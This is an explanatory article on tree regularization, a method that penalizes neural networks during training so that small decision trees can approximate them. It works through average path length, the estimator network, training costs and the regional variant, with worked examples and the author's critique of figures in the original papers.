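# Tree regularization: training neural networks that small decision trees can approximate

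## Neural networks, decision trees and simulatability

Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can approximate it. During training, a penalty discourages solutions that only a large tree could imitate. The aim is an accurate network whose predictions a person could roughly work out by hand, using a short series of yes-or-no tests. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on medical and speech data. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) added image benchmarks and a variant with a separate tree for each group of inputs.

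Both papers report networks that stay accurate while their trees stay small. The extent to which this holds is disputed, as is how well people can follow the trees. In the comments under *One way to think about ML transparency*, a LessWrong forum post about the method, one reader asked why anyone would use the network if the tree is interpretable. Another asked how to interpret the 10–15% of cases where the tree and network disagree. The post's author liked the general idea but found it hard to see how tree regularization could help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

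*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) uses the same name for an unrelated method that pushes language models toward the syntax trees of sentences.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, write this as

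$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

where σ is usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 1 and 0.5 the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.73. If this is the last unit in the network, 0.73 is the predicted probability of a "yes". Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The curve matters: without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

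Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For yes-or-no problems this is usually the logistic loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A prediction of 0.73 for a true "yes" gives a loss of 0.31, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.3. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how fast the loss would rise with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats many times. It only works if the loss changes smoothly as the weights change, and this requirement is a problem for any penalty based on decision trees.

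A network with enough weights can fit the accidents of its training examples as well as the pattern, and then it does worse on new data. The standard remedy is a regularization term, a second number added to the loss. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, training then looks for the weights W that minimize

$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \Psi(W)$$

Here yₙ is the true label of example n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction, Ψ is the penalty, and λ is the regularization strength, which sets the penalty's weight relative to prediction error.

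The two common penalties are L2, the sum of the squared weights, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. With λ at 0.1, L2 pulls a weight of 5 toward zero with a force of 1, but a weight of 0.01 with a force of only 0.002, so small weights keep shrinking but hardly ever reach zero. Fleuret explains in the lecture slides *L2 and L1 penalties* that this happens because the slope of the squared penalty is zero at zero. L1 pulls both weights with the same force of 0.1, which is enough to drive many weights in a network to exactly zero and leave it sparse.

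*One way to think about ML transparency* describes a regularizer as a preference for models in some region of the space of possible models. For L2, that region is where the weights are close to zero, but a regularizer can also favour properties other than small weights. Penalizing weights may make a network easier to follow, but Wu and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed.

### How a decision tree classifies

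A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, has a small one for the Iris data, a classic set of 150 flowers with 50 from each of three species:

```
petal width <= 0.80 cm?
  yes: setosa
  no:  petal width <= 1.75 cm?
         yes: versicolor
         no:  virginica
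```

The standard algorithm for growing such a tree, CART, works from the top down. At each node it tries the features and their possible thresholds, and keeps the pair that makes the two groups as pure as possible. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group (putting the first flower back) give different species. With three equally common species, the index starts at 0.67. The cut at 0.80 cm puts all 50 setosa on one side, with impurity 0, and leaves 50 versicolor and 50 virginica on the other, with impurity 0.5. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.33.

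The next cut separates the species less cleanly. Schematex's *Iris CART decision tree* puts 54 of the remaining 100 flowers at or below 1.75 cm, with an impurity of 0.17, which implies 49 versicolor and 5 virginica. The other 46 flowers are 1 versicolor and 45 virginica. The cut lowers the average impurity of these 100 flowers from 0.5 to 0.11, and the finished tree classifies 144 of all 150 flowers correctly.

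The algorithm is greedy, which means it takes the best cut available now and never goes back. Practical algorithms take this shortcut because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on and "no" otherwise, neither switch looks useful by itself, so the algorithm has nothing to guide its first cut. Trees can also be unstable, according to scikit-learn, because a small change in the data may produce a completely different one. Even in the Iris tree, the first cut is an arbitrary choice, because the one in Schematex's version, petal length at 2.45 cm, separates the setosa just as perfectly.

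Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with one threshold. On a plot of two features, the tree's boundaries are therefore axis-aligned, meaning vertical or horizontal, and they divide the plane into rectangles. If the true rule is "yes if the first feature exceeds the second", the boundary is a diagonal line. A single network unit with weights 1 and −1 can represent that line exactly, but a tree has to approximate it with a staircase, and each extra step requires another test.

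### What it means to simulate a model

The word "interpretable" is used loosely, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tried to separate its meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which applies to a model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

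A person can easily work through the Iris tree, since no flower needs more than two comparisons, but even a modest neural network takes too long. A network with ten inputs, two layers of 20 units and a single output needs 620 multiplications per prediction. At ten seconds each, they would take well over an hour and a half, not counting the activation functions. Wu and colleagues trained a network with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units on a toy problem with just two input features. With one output unit, that network needs 11,210 multiplications. They made it oversized on purpose, but their medical models were even harder to simulate, because those read a patient's record hour by hour or visit by visit and carry a hidden state from each step to the next.

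Lipton, though, granted that "reasonable" is subjective and argued that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact network. He also pointed out that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the work of using it. A tree 20 levels deep can have about a million leaves, yet any one input goes through only 20 tests. A person can simulate a single prediction from such a tree but clearly can't hold the whole tree in their head. Tree regularization considers the work per prediction and scores a tree by its average path length, the mean number of tests per input.

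Wu and colleagues wanted simulatability mainly for clinicians. A doctor who can work through a prediction can change one lab value and see how the result changes, check each step against medical knowledge, and perhaps notice that the prediction rests on a bias in the data. A list of important features would not allow this, because it leaves out how the model uses them to reach a prediction.

Lipton's sense of "simulatability" is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to decision trees and keeps them simulatable by capping their depth. The word is also used more loosely, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), to mean how far an explanation helps a person or program predict a model's outputs. A person could predict those outputs well without following any of the model's calculations.

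### Extracting a tree from a finished network

The idea of explaining a network with a tree is much older than tree regularization. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to match a trained network. Other methods of the period extracted rules from the network's weights, which requires a search that grows quickly with the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that n true-or-false inputs give on the order of 3ⁿ combinations to search, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. TREPAN instead treats the network as an oracle that returns an answer for any input, without using the weights.

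TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows the tree. In an ordinary decision tree, each split divides the examples further, so the deepest splits are based on only a few. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and use the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before each split. To choose which node to expand next, it multiplied the share of inputs that reach each node by the rate at which the tree disagrees with the network there. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05 and is expanded before a node that 40% reach with disagreement on a tenth, which scores 0.04.

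To judge the result, Craven and Shavlik used fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the extracted tree and the network give the same answer. This is separate from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. A tree can be faithful to a network and wrong along with it. Their comparison included trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | Directly trained tree (C4.5) accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Fidelity |
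|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees beat the directly trained ones on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. This may be partly because TREPAN allows richer tests, of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". But ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of test and learns from the true labels, also did worse than TREPAN on every task, though by only half a point on protein-coding DNA. So learning from the network does seem to have helped.

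I would be more careful about the size of the trees.

On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree had 10 tests and the C4.5 tree had 155. Counting each condition in the extracted tree's compound tests separately raises its total to 36. By the same count, both trees for the votes data have about 20. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility, which they called problematic to measure.

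Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If 5 patients in 100 die, a model that predicts survival for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die. The tree regularization papers instead report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases the model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for a "yes" changes. The area equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83.

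### Why ordinary networks resist

TREPAN's trees stayed small partly because Craven and Shavlik capped them at 15 internal nodes. They added that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network faithfully. When a tree is extracted after training, keeping it small enough to read may therefore make it a less accurate description of the network.

The cause is the training loss, which ordinarily measures only prediction error. A boundary that winds between the data points therefore has the same loss as a straight one that makes the same predictions at those points. Wu and colleagues proposed to intervene during training. They assumed that deep networks often have many optima (settings of the weights where training can settle) with similar accuracy, and hoped that some would be easier to imitate than others.

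The Iris flowers show how this could be true. There is a gap between the petal widths of setosa and those of the other two species. One network might separate them with a slanted line through the gap, another with a wavy line, and a third with a vertical line. None of the three would make a mistake on the 150 flowers, but a decision tree can reproduce only the vertical line with a single test on petal width.

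However, the premise requires an equally accurate network with a simpler decision boundary. A large number of optima doesn't guarantee this, because shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, gives a new set of weights that computes exactly the same function, which is just as hard to approximate with a tree. *Beyond Sparsity* presented the existence of a simpler network as a hope, and Wu and colleagues later conceded that in many domains there may be none.

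## How tree regularization works

Tree regularization changes the loss to penalize complicated decision boundaries more than simple ones. This is meant to steer training toward an accurate network with a simple boundary, if the problem has one.

### The case for building simplicity in

Wu and colleagues call extracting a simple tree from a trained network, as TREPAN does, "a somewhat ill-posed problem". Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that the tree sometimes has to be so deep that it defeats the purpose of extracting it.

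Ross wrote this master's thesis under Finale Doshi-Velez, one of the inventors of tree regularization. It places the method in a wider family of methods that penalize a model during training for poor explanations as well as wrong predictions. Earlier methods in the family worked on features. One penalizes a network for reacting to inputs that experts have marked as irrelevant, and another trains a text model to highlight the words behind each prediction. A decision tree adds a procedure for getting from the features to the prediction, which these methods lack.

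Tree regularization keeps the network's usual architecture, whereas some other designs build a tree into the network. Because the penalty is soft, the network can depart from the small tree wherever the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in the penalty. Wu and colleagues want it to do this on hard examples, which a small tree would predict poorly. The tree therefore remains an approximation at any regularization strength, and the user has to check afterwards how closely it matches the network.

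### The objective and the penalty

The training objective has the same form as for L1 and L2. Only the second term is new:

$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Here Ω(W) is the average path length (APL) of the tree extracted from the network with weights W. Computing it for one setting of the weights takes four steps:

1. Run the target network on a fixed set of reference inputs, normally taken from the training data, and round each predicted probability to a yes or a no.
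2. Grow a decision tree on these inputs with CART, using the network's answers as the labels.
3. Prune the tree by deleting any subtree that makes no difference to its performance on data held back from step 2.
4. Count the tests that each reference input goes through on its way to a leaf, and take the average.

The penalty does not depend on the true labels. A network that answers "no" to everything gets a penalty of zero because its tree is a single leaf with no tests. Only the prediction loss keeps the network from learning that solution.

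Without pruning, the penalty would be poorly defined. A tree can always grow an extra subtree whose leaves all give the same answer, which lengthens the paths without changing any predictions. The same network could then have several different APLs. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), which studies a variant with several trees, reports that when pruning was left out and the tree-growing program made random choices, the path lengths varied by chance and the networks ended up with strange decision boundaries that did not work well.

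The tree-growing step also has a setting, h, for the smallest number of inputs a leaf may hold. The default is 1, which lets the tree grow until it matches the network on almost every reference input. For their medical and speech data, Wu and colleagues set h to 1,000. A larger h gives a shorter tree for the same network, because the tree has to stop splitting earlier. In a tree predicting hospital deaths among sepsis patients, one leaf holds exactly 1,000 inputs, and the network gave one answer to 486 of them and the opposite answer to 514. With a smaller h, CART could have kept splitting there. APLs measured at different settings of h are therefore not directly comparable.

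### Average path length in a worked example

Wu and colleagues show two trees extracted for an artificial "signal and noise" problem. The data are 100 sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 binary features at each step. A signal process with five hidden states produces features 0 to 6, and an unrelated noise process produces features 7 to 13. The correct answer is "yes" when the signal process is in its first state and feature 0 is on. The target network can use information from earlier steps, but the tree can use only the current step.

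After training with a strong penalty (λ = 1,000), the extracted tree was this:

```
feature 0 on?
  no:  "no"                         2,546 inputs
  yes: feature 3 on?
         no:  "no"                  1,744 inputs
         yes: feature 4 on?
                yes: "no"             123 inputs
                no:  "yes"            587 inputs
```

The first 2,546 inputs need one test, the next 1,744 need two, and the remaining 710 need three. So

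$$\text{APL} = \frac{2{,}546 \times 1 + 1{,}744 \times 2 + 710 \times 3}{5{,}000} = \frac{8{,}164}{5{,}000} \approx 1.63$$

With a weak penalty (λ = 1), the same kind of network led to a much bigger tree. For each tree, the table shows how many inputs need a given number of tests.

| Tests needed | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,546 | 2,546 |
| 2 | 1,744 | 449 |
| 3 | 710 | 587 |
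| 4 | 0 | 161 |
| 5 | 0 | 153 |
| 6 | 0 | 334 |
| 8 | 0 | 770 |
| APL | 1.63 | 2.96 |

The weak-penalty tree contains nine tests to the other's three, and its longest path has eight tests instead of three. Its APL isn't even twice as high, because more than half of the inputs still leave after the first test. Wu and colleagues chose the average for this reason. They wanted to measure the work of making a typical prediction, and a count of all the tests in the tree would penalize a tree that handles most inputs quickly and needs long paths only for a few outliers. (They later tried a penalty on the total count, and it did worse.)

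But the average can hide long paths. The weak-penalty tree has an APL of 2.96, yet 770 inputs, or 15% of the total, need eight tests each. If the inputs were patients, those 770 might well be the difficult cases that a doctor most wants to check.

The small tree finds the relevant features and ignores the noise, which is a good result for three tests, but Wu and colleagues overstate it when they say the tree recovers the true process behind the data. When the signal process is in its first state, feature 3 is off half the time, so the tree's rule misses about half of the cases where the right answer is "yes". The second state produces the pattern "3 on, 4 off" a quarter of the time, which causes false alarms. A tree that looks at a single time step can't do much better, because the hidden state is only partly visible in any one step.

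Wu and colleagues report that networks with L1 or L2 penalties needed an APL of over 25 on this problem to reach the same AUC as a tree-regularized network with an APL of 10. But testing the same on-off feature twice on a path adds no information, so with 14 features no path should be longer than 14 tests. Either those trees had more inputs than the description mentions, or the plotted number is not the average defined above. Because of this discrepancy, I would not rely on the exact values.

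### Why the penalty has no gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the penalty changes when that weight changes slightly. APL nearly always stays the same, so its slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction for changing the weights. For example, increasing one weight by a millionth might raise a predicted probability from 0.7300 to 0.7301, which still rounds to "yes". Unless a reference input lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, every answer stays the same, CART grows the same tree, and the APL is still 1.63.

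When an answer does flip, the APL can jump. Suppose the answer for one of the 2,546 inputs in the top leaf of the small tree changes from "no" to "yes". To separate that input from the others, the tree needs at least one more test at that leaf, and all 2,546 inputs have to go through it. If the rest of the tree stays the same, the APL rises from 1.63 to at least 2.14. Pruning will often remove such a test, since it is unlikely to help on the held-back data, but this only makes the jumps rarer, and the penalty is still flat between them.

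Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of optimization that do not require a gradient. One estimated slopes by making small perturbations and observing the effect. The other used search algorithms such as Nelder–Mead, which only compares the function's values at different points. These attempts either took an unreasonable amount of computation or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point. The network in their simplest demonstration has 11,421 weights and biases, so perturbing each of them once would mean growing 11,421 trees for a single training step, and most of those trees would be identical.

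### The estimator network

The solution of Wu and colleagues was to train a second, separate neural network to predict the APL. This estimator network takes the complete list of the target network's weights as its input and outputs one number. It never sees a patient or a sound recording. Because it is itself a neural network, its output changes smoothly with its input, and the standard software can compute how the predicted APL would change with every weight of the target network. Training then uses the prediction, written with a hat, in place of the true penalty:

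$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\,\hat{\Omega}(W)$$

The estimator learns from examples like any other network. Each example pairs one setting of the target network's weights, Wⱼ, with the true APL at that setting, which the four steps above provide. With J such pairs, training looks for the estimator's own weights ξ that minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j, \xi)\right)^2 + \varepsilon \lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

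The first part is the estimator's squared error in predicting APL. If the true APL is 6, a prediction of 5 contributes 1 and a prediction of 3 contributes 9. The second part is an L2 penalty on the estimator, with a small strength ε.

The target network and the estimator train side by side. Each gradient step changes the target network's weights, and growing a tree for the new weights gives a new training pair for the estimator. After a number of steps, the program refits the estimator on the collected pairs, and the target network continues training with the updated penalty. In their medical and speech experiments, Wu and colleagues retrained the estimator every 25 steps, using 100 pairs each time.

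Ross notes that the second network could in principle learn to predict properties of the tree other than path length, such as how well the tree agrees with what experts already know. The construction could use any property that a program can compute for a given tree.

### Keeping the estimator accurate

The method's weak point is the accuracy of the estimator's path-length predictions. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies tree regularization to assessing the stability of electricity grids and warns that the estimator's performance directly affects how well the penalty works. If the estimator is wrong about which weights lead to short paths, the penalty pushes the target network toward weights that don't produce them.

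The estimator has far fewer units than the target network but many more weights, although Wu and colleagues describe it as small and expected it to be much smaller than the target in general. In the simplest demonstration, it has one hidden layer of 25 units, each with a separate weight for every one of the 11,421 numbers in the estimator's input. That comes to about 285,000 weights, 25 times as many as in the target network. For the image benchmarks, the same arithmetic gives about 19 million weights for the estimator and roughly 150,000 for the target.

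Examples are scarce because each gradient step yields only one. The demonstration has 350 training points in batches of 100, which makes four steps per pass through the data (an epoch) and about 1,000 steps in the whole run. Early in training there may be a few dozen examples. Wu and colleagues therefore added two kinds of artificial examples. They drew weight vectors at random and computed the true APL for each. They also restarted the target network several times from different random weights, trained it without the penalty, and recorded its weights during training.

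Without such extra data, the estimator has too little to learn from, and its predictions can be so poor that the penalty has almost no effect. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* reports this problem with several estimators at once, where the networks ended up with about the same decision boundaries as networks trained with no penalty. Random weight vectors are a crude remedy because most of them describe networks that look nothing like a partly trained one. Wu and colleagues later replaced them when they moved to several trees.

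As training continues, the target network's weights drift away from their starting values, so an estimator that still learns from early pairs will be inaccurate for the current network. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs from a moving window of recent steps, whose length they choose by trial. A higher learning rate makes pairs outdated sooner and so calls for a shorter window, but a shorter window leaves fewer pairs. Dropping old pairs also makes the estimator quicker to train.

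The window helps only if the estimator is periodically retrained on the new pairs. An estimator trained once at the start would soon have to predict the APL for weights far from any in its training data. Wu and colleagues plotted predicted and true APL over 300 epochs on the demonstration data, and the predictions followed the true values much better with retraining and extra data.

This is encouraging, but the squared error compares only values, and gradient descent uses only the estimator's slope. A hundred weight vectors can vary along at most 99 independent directions, while the target network can move in 11,421. The pairs contain no information about most of those directions, so the slope there depends on the estimator's starting weights and its L2 penalty. An estimator could match the true APL at every recorded step and still have a slope that points the wrong way for the next one.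 The experiments show that the slopes are good enough to produce smaller trees in practice, but not that they are correct.

### A demonstration on a parabola

To show what the penalty does to a decision boundary, Wu and colleagues used a problem with only two features, which fits on a flat plot. They scattered 500 points evenly over a square with sides from 0 to 1 and labelled a point positive if it lay above the parabola

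$$y = 5(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.4$$

They then flipped 10% of the labels in a band near the curve, to make the network more likely to draw a boundary around individual points. They set aside 30% of the data for testing. The target network was the deliberately oversized one described earlier. They trained it many times, with L1, L2 and tree penalties of different strengths.

The L1 penalty produced a boundary with sharp corners, and the L2 penalty produced a rounded one. When either penalty was strong, it produced what Wu and colleagues call "far-too-simple linear decision boundaries" in an earlier version of the paper. Only the tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical pieces. When trees had an APL between 0 and 5, the tree-regularized networks also had a higher AUC than the others.

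The positive region is a bowl that touches the top edge of the square and covers about 28% of its area. A box that runs from x = 0.24 to x = 0.76 and from y = 0.49 to the top edge differs from the bowl on just under 7% of the square. A tree can describe this box with three tests, and points scattered evenly over the square need about 1.9 of them on average. A single horizontal line takes only one test, but the best one gets about 22% of the square wrong because it also includes the top corners. Small trees can represent the box, but a penalty that only shrinks the weights has no particular tendency to produce it.

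The example suits the method because a box aligned with the plot's axes approximates the bowl fairly well. If the positive region were a thin diagonal stripe, a tree could only approximate it with a staircase shape, and a strong tree penalty would push the network to stop fitting the stripe.

The regularization strengths in this experiment ran from 0.0005 to 0.0045 for L1, from 0.05 to 2 for L2, and from 0.01 to 15,000 for the tree penalty. Strengths for different penalties aren't comparable, but 15,000 is odd even by itself. A network that predicts 0.5 for all 350 training points has a total logistic loss of 243 and an APL of zero, so it has no penalty. At a strength of 700, a network whose tree contains a single test has a penalty of 700. According to the formula, the best network at any of the higher strengths therefore gives every input the same answer.

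Yet Wu and colleagues report that networks trained with strong tree penalties can still predict well, so training evidently doesn't reach the minimum of the formula as written. One likely reason is that the estimator changes much more gradually than the true penalty, which has abrupt jumps, so even a huge λ has only a moderate effect on the weights. λ therefore can't be used to set how much error to accept for each test removed. A user has to train networks with many values of λ, measure the APL and AUC of each, and pick one.

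### What it costs

Tree regularization adds the work of growing trees for the training pairs, fitting the estimator, and running it at each step. Growing one tree takes little time. Wu and colleagues report 15.3 microseconds for 1,000 inputs with ten features, though they may have meant milliseconds, since sorting the features alone takes roughly 100,000 comparisons.

On TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, one epoch took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,116 seconds with L2, on a single ordinary processor. The difference is mostly time spent training the estimator. Training it only once every 25 epochs would add about 75 seconds to the average epoch instead of 1,860, for a total of 2,191 seconds, or 3.5% more than L2. Over the 300 epochs that Wu and colleagues used, training would take nearly 14 days with the estimator retrained every epoch, 7.6 days with it retrained every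 25 epochs, and a little over 7 days with L2.

Wu and colleagues sum this up as less than twice the cost of L2, but that holds for the speech data and not for all of their own timings. On the sepsis records, the same type of network went from 822 to 2,015 seconds per epoch, which is about two and a half times as long. They also timed a different setup on the sepsis data:

| Sepsis data, second setup | Seconds |
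|---|---|
| One epoch with L2 | 2.4 |
| One epoch with tree regularization | 5.9 |
| One refresh of the estimator | 21.4 |

Refreshing the estimator means sampling 1,000 new weight vectors, computing the APL for each, and training the estimator on them. Training would take more than 11 times as long as with L2 if the estimator were refreshed every epoch, and about 2.8 times as long if it were refreshed every 25 epochs.

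None of these figures is prohibitive for a small medical model, and several processors could share the work because the trees for different weight vectors are independent. The size of the target network is a more serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues say that their extra training data let the method scale to networks with hundreds of units. But the estimator takes every weight in the target network as an input, so for a network with a billion weights, even an estimator with 25 hidden units would need 25 billion weights of its own.

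### No guarantees

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tree regularization lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2, and they attribute this to the estimator. The L2 penalty is an explicit formula, so its exact slope can be computed at any setting of the weights, and a small enough step down that slope is certain to reduce the penalty. Tree regularization follows the slope of the estimator's predicted APL, so a step may leave the true APL unchanged or even raise it.

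Wu and colleagues reply that the estimator's errors don't last. If the target network's weights suddenly jump to a region the estimator has not been trained on, the next few steps may be bad. But those steps also produce new pairs from that region, and the estimator learns from them at the next retraining. Wu and colleagues add that their results hardly varied between runs.

I find the first half of this reasonable, but I have a reservation about the schedule. The reply depends on retraining the estimator every epoch, while the low overhead on the speech data depends on retraining it once every 25 epochs. On that less frequent schedule, a bad estimator could steer training for 25 epochs before it is corrected. Users have to choose between quick correction and negligible overhead, and the paper doesn't test how much is lost by choosing the latter.

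The evidence on whether repeated runs produce the same tree is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on the signal-and-noise problem with a strong penalty, each from different random weights. Seven led to exactly the three-test tree shown above. They describe the remaining trees as similar, and two of these are the same tree with extra tests on features 8 and 9, which are pure noise. But the tenth tree starts with feature 13, also noise, and shares only feature 3 with the majority. It answers "yes" to 99 of the 5,000 inputs, compared with 587 for the usual tree. One failure in ten is tolerable if someone notices it, but this one was easy to spot only because the experimenters knew which features were noise. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* reports that repeated runs often ended in different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable" before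 the experimenters added further refinements.

The estimator is used only during training. Once the network is trained, anyone can check the result by extracting a tree and computing the true APL by the four steps. If the penalty failed, the tree will be large, and the remedy is to train again.

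## Using a separate tree for each group of inputs

Some tasks may be too complicated for any small tree. For example, if a hospital wants the tree and the network to agree on at least 95% of patients, every tree that qualifies may be too big to follow. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2020) proposed a variant for such tasks. The user sorts the inputs into groups, or regions, before training, and the penalty favours networks that a separate small tree can approximate in each region. The result is a single network with one extracted tree per region.

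In many fields the groups already exist. Intensive care doctors think about surgical and cardiac patients differently, and Wu and colleagues suggest that biologists might accept one set of rules for diseases of deciduous plants and another for those of conifers.

### Between one tree and one explanation per input

Many other methods explain a single prediction, for example by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour around one patient. The explanation may be accurate for that patient, but a doctor can't tell whether it also applies to a similar one. When a tree is fitted to all cardiac patients, the doctor knows which patients it covers.

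Wu and colleagues compare the three approaches on a problem with two features, where the correct boundary follows one rule to the left of x = 0.4 and another to the right. With a penalty on one tree for all inputs, the network learned an overly simple boundary that ignored the change at 0.4. They then made the regions as small as possible to imitate explanations of single inputs. The resulting rules varied a lot between neighbouring points, and the overall boundary was complex. With two regions that met at 0.4, the network learned a simple boundary on each side.

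The comparison is a little unfair, because only the regional penalty used the information that the rule changes at 0.4. A single tree could represent the right answer by testing x ≤ 0.4 first and then applying the rule for that side. In general, if a few simple tests can sort inputs into their regions, separate trees can't describe anything that one larger tree couldn't. But the regional penalty doesn't count the tests that sort inputs into regions, and it can give a small region as much weight as a large one.

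### Why the penalty is the largest APL

The APL of a single tree is an average over all inputs, so a small group has little influence on it. If 900 patients need two tests each and 100 patients need eight, the APL is only 2.6. Regional tree regularization computes a separate APL for each region r, written Ωᵣ(W), and penalizes the largest:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \max_r \Omega_r(W)$$

If the two groups of patients were regions, the penalty would be 8.

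Penalizing the sum of the APLs can make training oversimplify one region's tree to reduce the total. Suppose the tree for region A applies one test to each input and the tree for region B applies five, so the APLs sum to six. Giving every input in A the same answer lowers the sum by one, as does removing one test from every path in B. If A's test contributes less to accuracy, training removes it first, and the tree for A is then useless. If the penalty is the maximum APL instead, removing A's test doesn't lower it, because the maximum is five either way.

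Wu and colleagues saw this happen on a toy problem with one simple and one complicated region. They trained with the sum from two starting points, and both times one region collapsed to a trivial rule. They describe the sum as equivalent to penalizing a single tree that first branches by region. This is exact only when the regions contain the same number of inputs, because a single tree's APL weights every input equally, while the sum weights every region equally.

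The paper also calls the maximum an "L0 norm", but that term normally means the number of nonzero entries, which would be 2 for APLs of 5 and 1. The maximum is usually called the infinity norm.

### From the maximum to sparsemax

A plain maximum has a different problem, because it penalizes only one region at a time while all regions share the network's weights. Suppose two regions have APLs of 3.0 and 2.9. A step that lowers the first to 2.8 might raise the second to 3.1, since the penalty doesn't discourage this, and the next step might undo the change. Wu and colleagues found that learning was slow and often got stuck alternating between regions in this way.

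Wu and colleagues wanted a penalty that could work on several complicated regions at once and leave the simple ones alone, so they used sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. Softmax, the standard smooth replacement for a maximum, gives every region some weight. With APLs of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0, the softmax weights are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, so the penalty would still push the simplest region to become simpler.

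Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every APL, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the number so that the results add up to 1. For 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0, the number is 2.3:

| Region | APL | APL minus 2.3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0 |

A region whose APL is at least one full test below the largest always gets a weight of zero. (The pseudocode in an earlier version of the paper sorts the APLs in the wrong order. Followed literally, it gives weights of 1.13, 0.73 and 0 for this example, which add up to more than 1.)

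Wu and colleagues do not give a formula for how these weights enter the loss. Their pseudocode stops once it has the weights, and a figure caption adds that regions with zero weight "do not contribute to the objective function". The most natural reading is a weighted sum of the predicted APLs:

$$\hat\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \sum_r p_r\,\hat\Omega_r(W)$$

In the example, this comes to 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 2.88, slightly below the true maximum of 3.0.

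Under this reading, it matters whether the software treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. If it does, the penalty pushes down on A and B with strengths 0.7 and 0.3. If it doesn't, the strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, because the weights depend on the APLs. With APLs of 3.0 and 2.4, the strengths would be 1.1 and −0.1, so the penalty would push slightly towards a more complicated tree in B. Holding the weights constant avoids this.

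### Keeping several estimators accurate

Each region needs its own estimator network. Small changes in the target network's weights can greatly affect a single region, so the estimators go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues recommend retraining them often, for example every 50 gradient steps, and describe three other refinements.

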